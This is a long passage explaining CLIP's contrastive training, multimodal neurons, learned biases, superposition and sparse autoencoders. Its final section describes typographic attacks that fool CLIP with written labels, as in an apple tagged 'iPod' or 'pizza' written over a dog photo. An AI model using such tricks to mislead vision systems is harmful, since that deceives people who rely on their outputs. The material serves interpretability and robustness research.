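CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. The text encoder is a transformer, the design behind most language models. The image encoder is a ResNet in some versions of CLIP and a vision transformer in others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million images and their captions.

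To compare an image I with a text t, CLIP takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, u and v:

s(I, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

During training, CLIP has to pick out the text that came with each image from a set of candidates that mostly belong to other images. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model in January 2021, puts the number of candidates at 32,768. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities:

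p(t | I) = exp(k · s(I, t)) / Σ_t′ exp(k · s(I, t′))

The sum runs over all the candidate texts, and k is a scale factor that CLIP learns along with its weights. The loss is −log p for the correct text, averaged with the corresponding loss for picking the right image for each text. Gradient descent pulls the embeddings of an image and its own text together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so researchers call this contrastive training. OpenAI first tried training a network to produce the captions, but the contrastive method was 4 to 10 times as efficient in small and medium experiments.

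Anyone can turn a trained CLIP model into a classifier by writing the names of the classes. To separate dogs from cats, CLIP compares each photograph with the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". If the cosine similarities are 0.27 and 0.24 and the scale factor k is 100, "dog" gets a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example images. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the labeled training images.

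A linear probe is a different way to get answers out of a network. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, records its activations h for a set of labeled images, and trains a single layer of weights to predict the labels:

score of class c = b_c + Σ_j w_cj h_j

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. OpenAI found that a probe on CLIP's features was almost 10% more accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot classification, but on average no better on seven image datasets designed to test robustness.

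### The Spider-Man neuron

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes the discovery in its notes on contributions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov then found a Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples, and later found many similar neurons. Cammarata saw that they resembled neurons in the human brain, the best known of which responds to the actress Halle Berry.

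The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares it with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people.

| Kind of image | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Spiders, and Spider-Man in costume | People's faces |
| Drawings | Spider-Man comics and spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
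| Written words | "Spider" and some others | No significant response |

CLIP is trained to make its image encoder and text encoder agree, so a match between a photograph of a spider and the typed word "spider" is expected. It is more surprising that the image encoder alone responds to both, because it receives only pixels and has to recognize the shapes of the letters and connect them with the animal. OpenAI says that standard ImageNet models don't learn to read in this way, although they can have neurons that detect the presence of text. The table compares one hand-picked neuron from each network, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

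The neurons don't seem to depend on contrastive training. Goh and colleagues also looked at a version of the model that OpenAI had trained to predict captions in earlier experiments, and its features seemed fairly similar.

### How the team examined a neuron

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer in four CLIP models, mainly the 2,560 channels of RN50x4. They looked at synthetic images and dataset examples for each neuron, as earlier researchers had done with InceptionV1. They also rendered English words as images, fed these to the image encoder and listed the words that activated each neuron most. This list quickly shows whether a neuron responds to writing and often suggests a name for it.

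Synthetic images were harder to interpret, because ordinary synthesis handles multifaceted neurons poorly, and these respond to things as different as smiling faces and the word "joy". The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses a theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture:

1. Collect images that fit the theme.
2. Train a linear probe on an earlier layer of CLIP to distinguish them from ordinary photographs.
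3. Synthesize an image that excites the neuron through the earlier-layer features that the probe associates with the theme.

The last step maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of the earlier layer's activations for the image x, and f is the part of the network that turns them into the neuron's activation. The gradient ∇f is the slope of that activation with respect to each earlier channel, w is the list of the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

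Goh and colleagues found that adding the simpler term wᵀg(x), which rewards anything that fits the theme, gave much worse images. Suppose the theme is faces, and the earlier layer has one channel for smiles and one for noses, each with a probe weight of 1. The happiness neuron has a slope of 2 with respect to smiles and 0 with respect to noses. The simpler term rewards a nose as much as a smile. Including the gradient doubles the reward for a smile and removes the reward for a nose, so the program draws only the parts of a face that affect the neuron.

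The method supports narrower conclusions than ordinary synthesis. An image made with the face theme shows which kind of face excites the neuron, but because the researcher chose the theme, the image is not evidence that the neuron responds to faces more than to other things. The team also had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and did not know why.

For a few neurons, Cammarata repeated the blind labeling he had used for curve detectors, sorting more than 1,500 images. Finding enough images at the most extreme activation levels required running millions through the network. As with the curve detectors, this method measures what share of the images at each level belongs to a category, but not what share of the category the neuron misses.

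### How many neurons make sense

The team sampled 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, with each facet interpretable, and 6% remained unexplained. People could also interpret 76% of the units in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on places, although the two studies used different criteria. CLIP's neurons are therefore more notable for what they respond to than for how many of them people can interpret.

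Goh and colleagues sorted a selection by hand into families. The table describes some of them.

| Family | What excites its neurons |
|---|---|
| Religion | The symbols, buildings and texts of one religion |
| Fictional universe | Characters and ideas from one set of stories, such as Star Wars |
| Art style | A way of drawing, rendering or photographing |
| Time | Anything that places the image in a season, a month, a year or an era |
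| Color | Objects of one color; the yellow neuron also responds to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Counting | A particular number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Typographic | Spelling, such as words that end in "-ing" |

A neuron's label can make the model seem more capable than it is. CLIP has counting neurons, but zero-shot CLIP did only slightly better than guessing when OpenAI tested it on counting objects. The typographic neurons were also unexpected, because a network that can read a word might seem to have no further use for its spelling. Goh and colleagues suspect that these neurons help with text CLIP can't fully read.

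CLIP can also read a few words in other languages, although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. One neuron for positive messages responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the matching region, but apparently only because CLIP associates the look of the script with the place.

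Some polysemantic neurons combine things whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that they may have formed early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet distinguish the words. They didn't rule out coincidence, and a neuron with many facets has many chances to include two that look related.

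Later studies found CLIP's neurons less tidy than the 76% suggests. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined CLIP models with vision transformers. They traced how each neuron affects the final embedding through the attention heads of later layers, which move information between image patches. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images and pushed the embedding in roughly one direction. Because image and text embeddings share a space, the researchers could approximate this direction as a weighted sum of word embeddings. The words for a single neuron often named unrelated things, such as ships and cars.

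A sum of up to 128 texts nearly always includes several subjects, so the lists alone are weak evidence of polysemantic neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues did check that the listed concepts predict which images activate the neuron. But they studied different layers in a different kind of network, so their results don't directly contradict those for RN50x4. In another CLIP transformer, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found a group of neurons that clearly preferred a single feature of simple drawn shapes. Other neurons showed no such preference, perhaps because the drawings lacked the features those neurons detect.

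*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) examines the last convolutional layer of two larger CLIP ResNets. This layer's output goes to 48 or more attention heads. Each head combines activations from across the image in its own way and applies its own weights, so one neuron can affect the embedding differently through different heads. When the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with a single direction, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy didn't change when they used a separate direction for each combination of a neuron and a head.

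Neuron 624 in their model responded to butterflies in general, while its effect through head 21 was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Even these neuron-head pairs were polysemantic, though less so than whole neurons. A label such as "butterfly neuron" therefore covers several related effects, and someone who looks only at the images that activate the neuron most strongly may miss the differences.

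### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model the team examined. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Cammarata labeled about 650 images from across the neuron's activation range, and over 90% of those that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump.

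Lower activation levels show what the neuron associates with Trump. Goh and colleagues searched the web for photographs of various people giving a speech at a microphone, kept those that showed the face clearly, and measured the neuron's response. Using similar scenes for everyone makes it less likely that podiums or crowds explain the differences. The neuron fired for Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, but less than for Trump himself. Goh and colleagues describe the responses as a landscape of associations with Trump as the highest peak.

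The most negative values came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. The labeled set contained only four images related to Black or gay rights, so the researchers also tested the top ten web images for "black rights" and for "gay rights", which they chose without first looking at the activations. These images reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., had a stronger effect than general ones, such as a group of teenagers with raised fists.

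These values are inputs to the rectifier, which sets them all to zero. They show what serves as evidence against Trump in the earlier layers, but later layers receive the same zero from this neuron whether an image shows Martin Luther King Jr. or merely fails to activate it.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Which people get their own neuron varies between models, but it seems to depend on how often they appear in the data and how strongly others react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton too. Another neuron in this family responds to Jesus, including crosses, paintings of him and his written name. The Hitler neuron also responds to Nazi symbols and to loosely related things such as German food.

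### Regions on an unlabeled map

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities in one part of the world, and also to its architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and most common ethnicity. Many of them also respond to their own region on an unlabeled world map. These responses seem strongest at coastlines with a distinctive shape, such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa or the Cape York Peninsula for Australia.

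The maps make a good test because they look almost nothing like a city's name or a style of building. A response on a single map could still be an accident, so Goh and colleagues recommend checking that the neuron fires for the same region on several maps and responds to the names of places there.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" estimated the number of region neurons from the words that activated each neuron most. In the RN50x4 model, the top five words were all geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. This count leaves out neurons whose words only suggest a place, such as "hockey" for Canada. Adjusting for these cases raised the estimate to about 4%, or as much as 8% with a looser definition. Counting the neurons that respond to a world map would have given too low a number, because neurons for smaller regions often don't respond to one.

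The regions range in size from the US West Coast to the Northern Hemisphere. The hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forests as well as to the northern third of the map. A neuron for a large region often doesn't fire when a more specific one does. The general United States neuron, for example, usually doesn't respond to the names of American cities. The team found no neuron for some places, including San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognizes photographs of that city.

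RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. By the team's count, that is about 4% of its region neurons, though Africa has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Goh and colleagues had feared that a model trained on English text would treat Africa as a single place, and were struck that it did not. When they synthesized an image for the South African neuron, it contained the word "Imbewu", which they had to look up and found was the name of a South African television drama.

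Cammarata labeled more than 400 images for one of the three, a neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations were far more common, and the images that produced them mostly showed people of African descent. The team suggests this is because every picture of a person contains weak evidence about where it was taken, while flags are rare but provide strong evidence.

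Someone who looked only at the top dataset examples would mistake this neuron for a detector of national symbols and miss that it responds to ethnicity in most of the images that activate it.

### Emotions as sums of neurons

CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and the surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden. These neurons detect signs that people associate with an emotion, but facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what the person in the picture feels.

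English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked how the image encoder represents the rest. They approximated the match between an image and a text as

score = (xᵀ W y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, y is the text embedding, and W is a weight matrix. The formula leaves out where things are in the image. For a fixed text, the product Wy gives each neuron a weight, so a sentence such as "I am feeling jealous" acts like a linear probe that needs no training.

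The team computed these weights for three different sentences per emotion and looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. This gave short formulas:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

Because these are sums, one neuron can support several emotions. The table shows two made-up images, with every weight set to 1.

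| Image | Success | Relaxed | Grumpy | Score for "jealous" | Score for "bored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frowning athlete beside someone else's trophy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A frowning student slumped in a chair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The frown raises both scores equally, and the rest of the scene decides between them.

To check the approximation, the researchers gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each formula and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased. This is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the match, but the check covered only one neuron per formula. The formulas also simplify the model, because the procedure favored short lists and the team removed some neurons by hand for responding to pairs of letters or words.

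When Goh and colleagues compressed the weights for all the listed emotions into two factors, they roughly recovered two axes that psychologists often use, pleasant versus unpleasant and calm versus excited. With seven factors, they nearly reproduced the seven groups in a well-known chart of feelings, but with a group for affection in place of disgust. The weights depend on the text embeddings, so this structure may largely reflect how people write about emotions.

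One neuron represents a broader category, labeled mental illness. It responds most strongly to words such as "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. Its most negative activations are for sports, exercise and concerts. The neuron also contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", so the model uses some of the same evidence for clinical conditions and everyday emotions.

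### Three neurons per class

Goh and colleagues used a sparse linear probe, one in which most weights are zero, to see how CLIP's neurons might combine to recognize ImageNet's classes. The probe used about three neurons per class on average, and its top five guesses included the correct class for 56.4% of the images. Random guessing would give 0.5%, and a single InceptionV1 network reaches about 90%. A few of CLIP's neurons therefore carry a lot of information about ImageNet's classes, even though OpenAI had not trained CLIP on them.

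The weights are few enough to read. A bird neuron supports the classes for bald eagles, magpies, jays and other birds, a dog neuron supports many breeds, and a string neuron supports guitars, violins and banjos. Another neuron groups classes related to being underwater, which isn't a WordNet category.

Goh and colleagues were surprised that the neurons roughly mirrored WordNet's hierarchy, and suggested that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. A simpler explanation is that the captions already group things this way, since people write "bird" under photographs of both magpies and eagles. CLIP was not given WordNet's hierarchy, but it learned from hundreds of millions of texts by people who use similar categories.

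### Harmful associations

CLIP also learned prejudices from the captions. OpenAI's announcement of the multimodal neurons lists a "Middle East" neuron (number 1895) associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The last resembles errors by earlier photo-tagging systems, which the company calls unacceptable. Several of the emotion formulas are also troubling. A neuron for overweight people contributes to "confident", and one for Asian culture contributes to "pressured".

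Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", but also "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the association wasn't limited to this neuron, they compared words using the activations of the whole layer. They rendered each word as an image, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to "Terrorist", the highest of any word that didn't contain "terror".

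The subtraction matters because all the images show black letters on a white background. Suppose a layer has three neurons, the first of which detects black text. Two unrelated words might give activations of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. If the average over all words is close to (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves about (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine near 0. Without the subtraction, the cosine between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, which would have greatly exaggerated the association.

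The value of 0.52 shows that CLIP's image encoder treats the written words as related. It does not show how CLIP would classify a photograph of a Muslim, which depends partly on the labels the user provides. In one of OpenAI's tests, CLIP classified portraits using labels for race and a few offensive ones, such as "criminal" and "animal". It put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under into an offensive category. Adding the label "child" reduced the rate to about 8.7%. OpenAI did not trace these errors to particular neurons.

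A model can have a neuron for a sensitive subject without being prejudiced. Goh and colleagues describe a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and point out that it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. They regard such neurons as warning signs of where to look for bias. Labels written by people can guide this search only partly, because people tend to check for biases they already have in mind. The team's example of a bias people might miss is a model that treats parents differently when a child's drawing hangs in the background.

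### Why captions might produce such features

An ImageNet label such as "groom" requires the network to recognize one kind of thing, while a caption can mention anything its writer knows about the picture. To match a photograph of a stadium with its caption, a model may have to recognize the sport and perhaps the players. For a photograph of a politician's speech, identifying the speaker and the topic helps. Goh and colleagues argue that representing people, places and moods therefore helps the image encoder match pictures with captions.

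"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also describes how the text encoder can push the image encoder toward abstract features. Language models learn abstract features for topics, but CLIP can benefit from such a feature only if both encoders have it, so either the text encoder drops its feature for the topic or the image encoder learns to detect the topic. Researchers often hope to "ground" a language model by connecting words with images. The paper calls the effect in CLIP "inverse grounding" because the image encoder takes on abstractions from language.

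Reading has a more direct cause, since many captions repeat words that appear in the picture. When the caption of a book cover is the book's title, for example, reading the cover is the easiest way to match the two. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined nearly 2 billion images and captions in LAION-2B, a public collection that others have used to train CLIP models. They found text in about 55% of the images. About 15% of the words in the captions also appeared in the image, or 30% when they allowed for small spelling differences.

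Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on selected parts of the collection. Models trained on captions that repeated the text in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to classify other images. This supports the idea that models learn to read from such captions. The percentages may not hold for OpenAI's own data, because the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard poor matches between images and captions. Lin and colleagues showed that this CLIP tends to give high scores to images whose text matches the caption, so the filter probably increased the share of such images.

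These explanations make it plausible that CLIP recognizes written words and represents abstract subjects, but they don't fully explain why a written word and a photograph activate the same neuron. A picture of the word "spider" and a photograph of a spider both have to match captions about spiders, so their final embeddings should be similar, but two separate neurons could produce that similarity as well as one. The word and the photograph may share a neuron because the layer has only 2,560 channels to represent everything that captions mention.

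Neuroscientists sometimes call similar cells in the brain "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues avoid the term for CLIP because it might encourage people to read too much into these neurons. They prefer to think of each one as the visual version of a topic feature. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists, so "morning" is close to "breakfast". Similarly, CLIP's morning neuron responds to pictures of breakfast, and its neuron for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama. That weak response makes sense if the neuron detects Barack Obama as a topic, since a detector for the concept of Barack Obama should exclude his wife.

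## Features that no single neuron holds

No one has found a San Francisco neuron in CLIP, yet when researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through the model, it often recognized the city and sometimes even a neighborhood, such as Twin Peaks. The researchers traced which neurons contributed and found no neat breakdown into simpler concepts, such as "California" and "city". By contrast, CLIP represents "jealous" as roughly success plus grumpy. They think the information about San Francisco lies in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, or in some more complicated structure.

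CLIP's final embedding must have a direction for San Francisco, because the model recognizes the city by comparing an image's embedding with that of the words "San Francisco". It is unclear how the earlier layers represent the city.

### More features than neurons

A simpler case occurs in InceptionV1, where one neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron. Olah and colleagues found that it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they call superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so the mixing isn't a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think it saves neurons for more important tasks.

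For example, two numbers can store three features if each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for flowers. To store an image, the network adds the directions of the features it contains. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero.

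| Image contains | Stored numbers | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "car" | Reading for "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, as with dogs and cars in ImageNet. Someone who examined the two numbers separately would see that the first is positive only for dogs and the second only for cars, and might conclude that the network had no feature for flowers.

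Activations that have passed through a rectifier can't be negative, so real layers need other arrangements, but they also have far more room for features. A layer with n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and features stored along these directions barely interfere with one another.

### Undoing the mixture

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original features from the mixture. It approximates a layer's activations x as

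x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, b is a constant, and f_i(x) is the feature's activation, which the autoencoder computes from x with a layer of weights and a rectifier. Training leaves the original network unchanged and minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. In the example above, the autoencoder could rebuild the flower's numbers, (−0.5, −0.87), from the directions (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With a single feature pointing in the flower's own direction, the penalty would be only λ, so training favors that feature. The autoencoder receives no labels, so researchers have to work out afterward what each feature means.

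In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The curve detectors in mixed3b were a good test case because earlier researchers had already shown which orientations the known neurons missed. Gorton tested the new features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations those neurons did not cover.

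The autoencoders also split neurons with several meanings. One neuron in mixed3b, which had seemed to detect object boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, separated into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty λ. As the penalty rose, the third feature's highest activation fell and the highest activations of the two single-curve features grew, which supports the suspicion.

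Gorton calls the work a very early report and doesn't claim to have tested how typical the examples are. The number of new curve features may also be unimportant. If all the curve neurons read from one continuous curve feature, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argued in 2026, an autoencoder could place any number of detectors around the circle. The new features would still show that the layer represents the missing orientations.

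### Predicting mistakes from a neuron's words

In CLIP, switching off a neuron reveals little about its role, because many neurons encode the same thing and later layers compensate for the loss. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer with averages, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. Accuracy was 29.6% when they instead averaged out only what those neurons contribute to the output through later attention heads, which gives later layers no chance to compensate. They therefore used this contribution to describe each neuron with a weighted list of words. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

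If a neuron has unrelated meanings, an image that shows one of them might push CLIP toward another. To test this, the researchers tried to produce pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer:

1. They selected the 100 neurons that mattered most for distinguishing "dog" from "deer".
2. From these neurons' lists, they took the 25 words that pushed hardest toward "deer", leaving out synonyms of "deer".
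3. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes that combined some of these words with a dog, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures.
4. The researchers discarded pictures that showed a deer or lacked a dog.

The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified. The comparisons used words from random neurons and words whose embeddings were closest to the difference between the two classes.

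| Picture shows → CLIP's answer | Words from the selected neurons | Words closest to the class difference | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The selected neurons gave the best results for every pair, although their lead for birds and frogs is within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the unrelated words on a neuron's list reflect something real in the model. But the effect is usually weak, since CLIP classified most of the pictures correctly.

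### Do joint features need CLIP's training?

CLIP learned from images and captions together, but *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examined a captioning system whose two main parts were trained separately. Its image network, BEIT, was trained without text, and its language model, GPT-J, was trained without images. A single layer of weights, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J.

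The translation seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in that layer. If the layer did all the translation, it would turn a picture of a horse into something close to GPT-J's input for the word "horse". But when the researchers found the words nearest to the layer's outputs, those words fit the images no better than words chosen from random points.

To find the neurons responsible for a caption word, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the slope of the word's score with respect to that activation. They used the neuron's output weights to see which words it makes more likely. One neuron fires for image patches that show horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, out of about 460,000, lowered the probability of the caption's first noun by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons had little effect.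 Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the top-scoring neurons for their influence on that noun.

These neurons are multimodal in a different sense from CLIP's. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to pictures of written words, whereas the horse neuron responds to a picture and makes related words more likely in the caption. The result shows that a language model can develop units useful for describing images before it receives any images, but the researchers studied only one system, and its connecting layer learned from pairs of images and captions.

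In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found joint features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer while it processed text. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training had included no images. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

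The autoencoder could not have learned the connection between text and images, so that connection must already have existed in Claude. But Claude must have learned to process images at some point, so this is weaker evidence than GPT-J's neurons about what a model can learn from text alone. It still suggests that features that respond to both text and images can form in a model built mainly to produce text.

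Anthropic lists San Francisco among the features that respond to images as well as names. The smallest autoencoder had one San Francisco feature, the next had two narrower ones, and the largest had eleven, so the number of features for a city depends on the size of the autoencoder. This supports OpenAI's guess that a model can store a city as a direction, although the evidence comes from a different model.

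Someone inspecting individual neurons would have missed most of these features. Of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Even the largest autoencoder was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training text usually had no feature of their own.

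A feature's label can mislead, just as a neuron's can. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Its strong activations fit the label well, and the researchers consider these the most important for the model's behavior.

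### How far to trust the recovered features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to CLIP itself in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They artificially raised the activations of features and neurons and measured how CLIP's choice among 5,000 words changed. They could steer CLIP toward about 50 of the words using a quarter of one layer's neurons, and toward about 550 using a quarter of the autoencoder's features. Similar proportions of neurons and features were steerable, so the advantage comes largely from having many more features than neurons. The representation was also less sparse than in the language model GPT-2, with typically 300 to 700 active features per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per word or word fragment.

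A more basic doubt is whether autoencoders find the features a network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data made by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

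They also trained autoencoders on language models while holding either the feature directions or the weights that determine when features fire at or near random values. The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and did about as well in tests of editing the model's behavior. Such scores evidently can't show that training has found the model's own features.

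The comparison looks better for image networks in at least one respect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations of vision networks more accurately than autoencoders with random directions, and used fewer active features. But a feature can improve both reconstruction and sparsity without matching anything a person would recognize.

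Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared sparse autoencoder features from CLIP and DINOv2 with labels that people had given to images. They then generated pairs of images that differed in one property, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. A feature that matches "striped belly" should switch on when the stripes appear. Larger autoencoders, which have more features, matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to such changes. The new tests could distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which several common measures of quality could not do reliably.

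The measures also disagree with one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activations on other images. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate strongly with any standard measure. In a small user study, it agreed somewhat with people's own predictions (a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images). Low scores may be partly due to the captions, which leave out much of what a patch shows.

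### What becomes of the neuron findings

The evidence that particular neurons detect curves or faces holds despite superposition. Those neurons responded as predicted in direct tests, and Gorton's autoencoder found features that closely match the known curve neurons, though it wasn't trained to look for them. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues also showed that many features in AlexNet line up with single neurons, so superposition doesn't make single neurons arbitrary. The low correlations in Claude may not carry over to such networks, because the autoencoders used on Claude were applied to a layer whose individual components have no special role.

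Features spread across several neurons affect the interpretation of negative findings more than positive ones. If removing a neuron does little damage, other neurons may hold the same feature. The number of interpretable neurons is also a poor estimate of how many features a layer has. Goh and colleagues found few neurons for Africa in CLIP, but the layer may represent many African places with combinations of neurons, as it does San Francisco, without a neuron for any of them.

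## Typographic attacks on CLIP and its successors

Knowing what a network's neurons respond to should let us predict some of its mistakes. For example, if one of CLIP's multimodal neurons responds both to piggy banks and to written dollar signs, later layers can't distinguish the two from its activation alone. Writing on an object should therefore make CLIP more likely to identify the object as whatever the writing stands for.

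Goh and colleagues tested this prediction and called the method a typographic attack. Alec Radford had proposed it after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that it worked. The researchers put handwritten labels on common objects, and CLIP often classified them by their labels. In the best-known example, it classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

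Digitally added text has the same effect. For one photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With the word "pizza" written across the picture eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

### How often the attack succeeds

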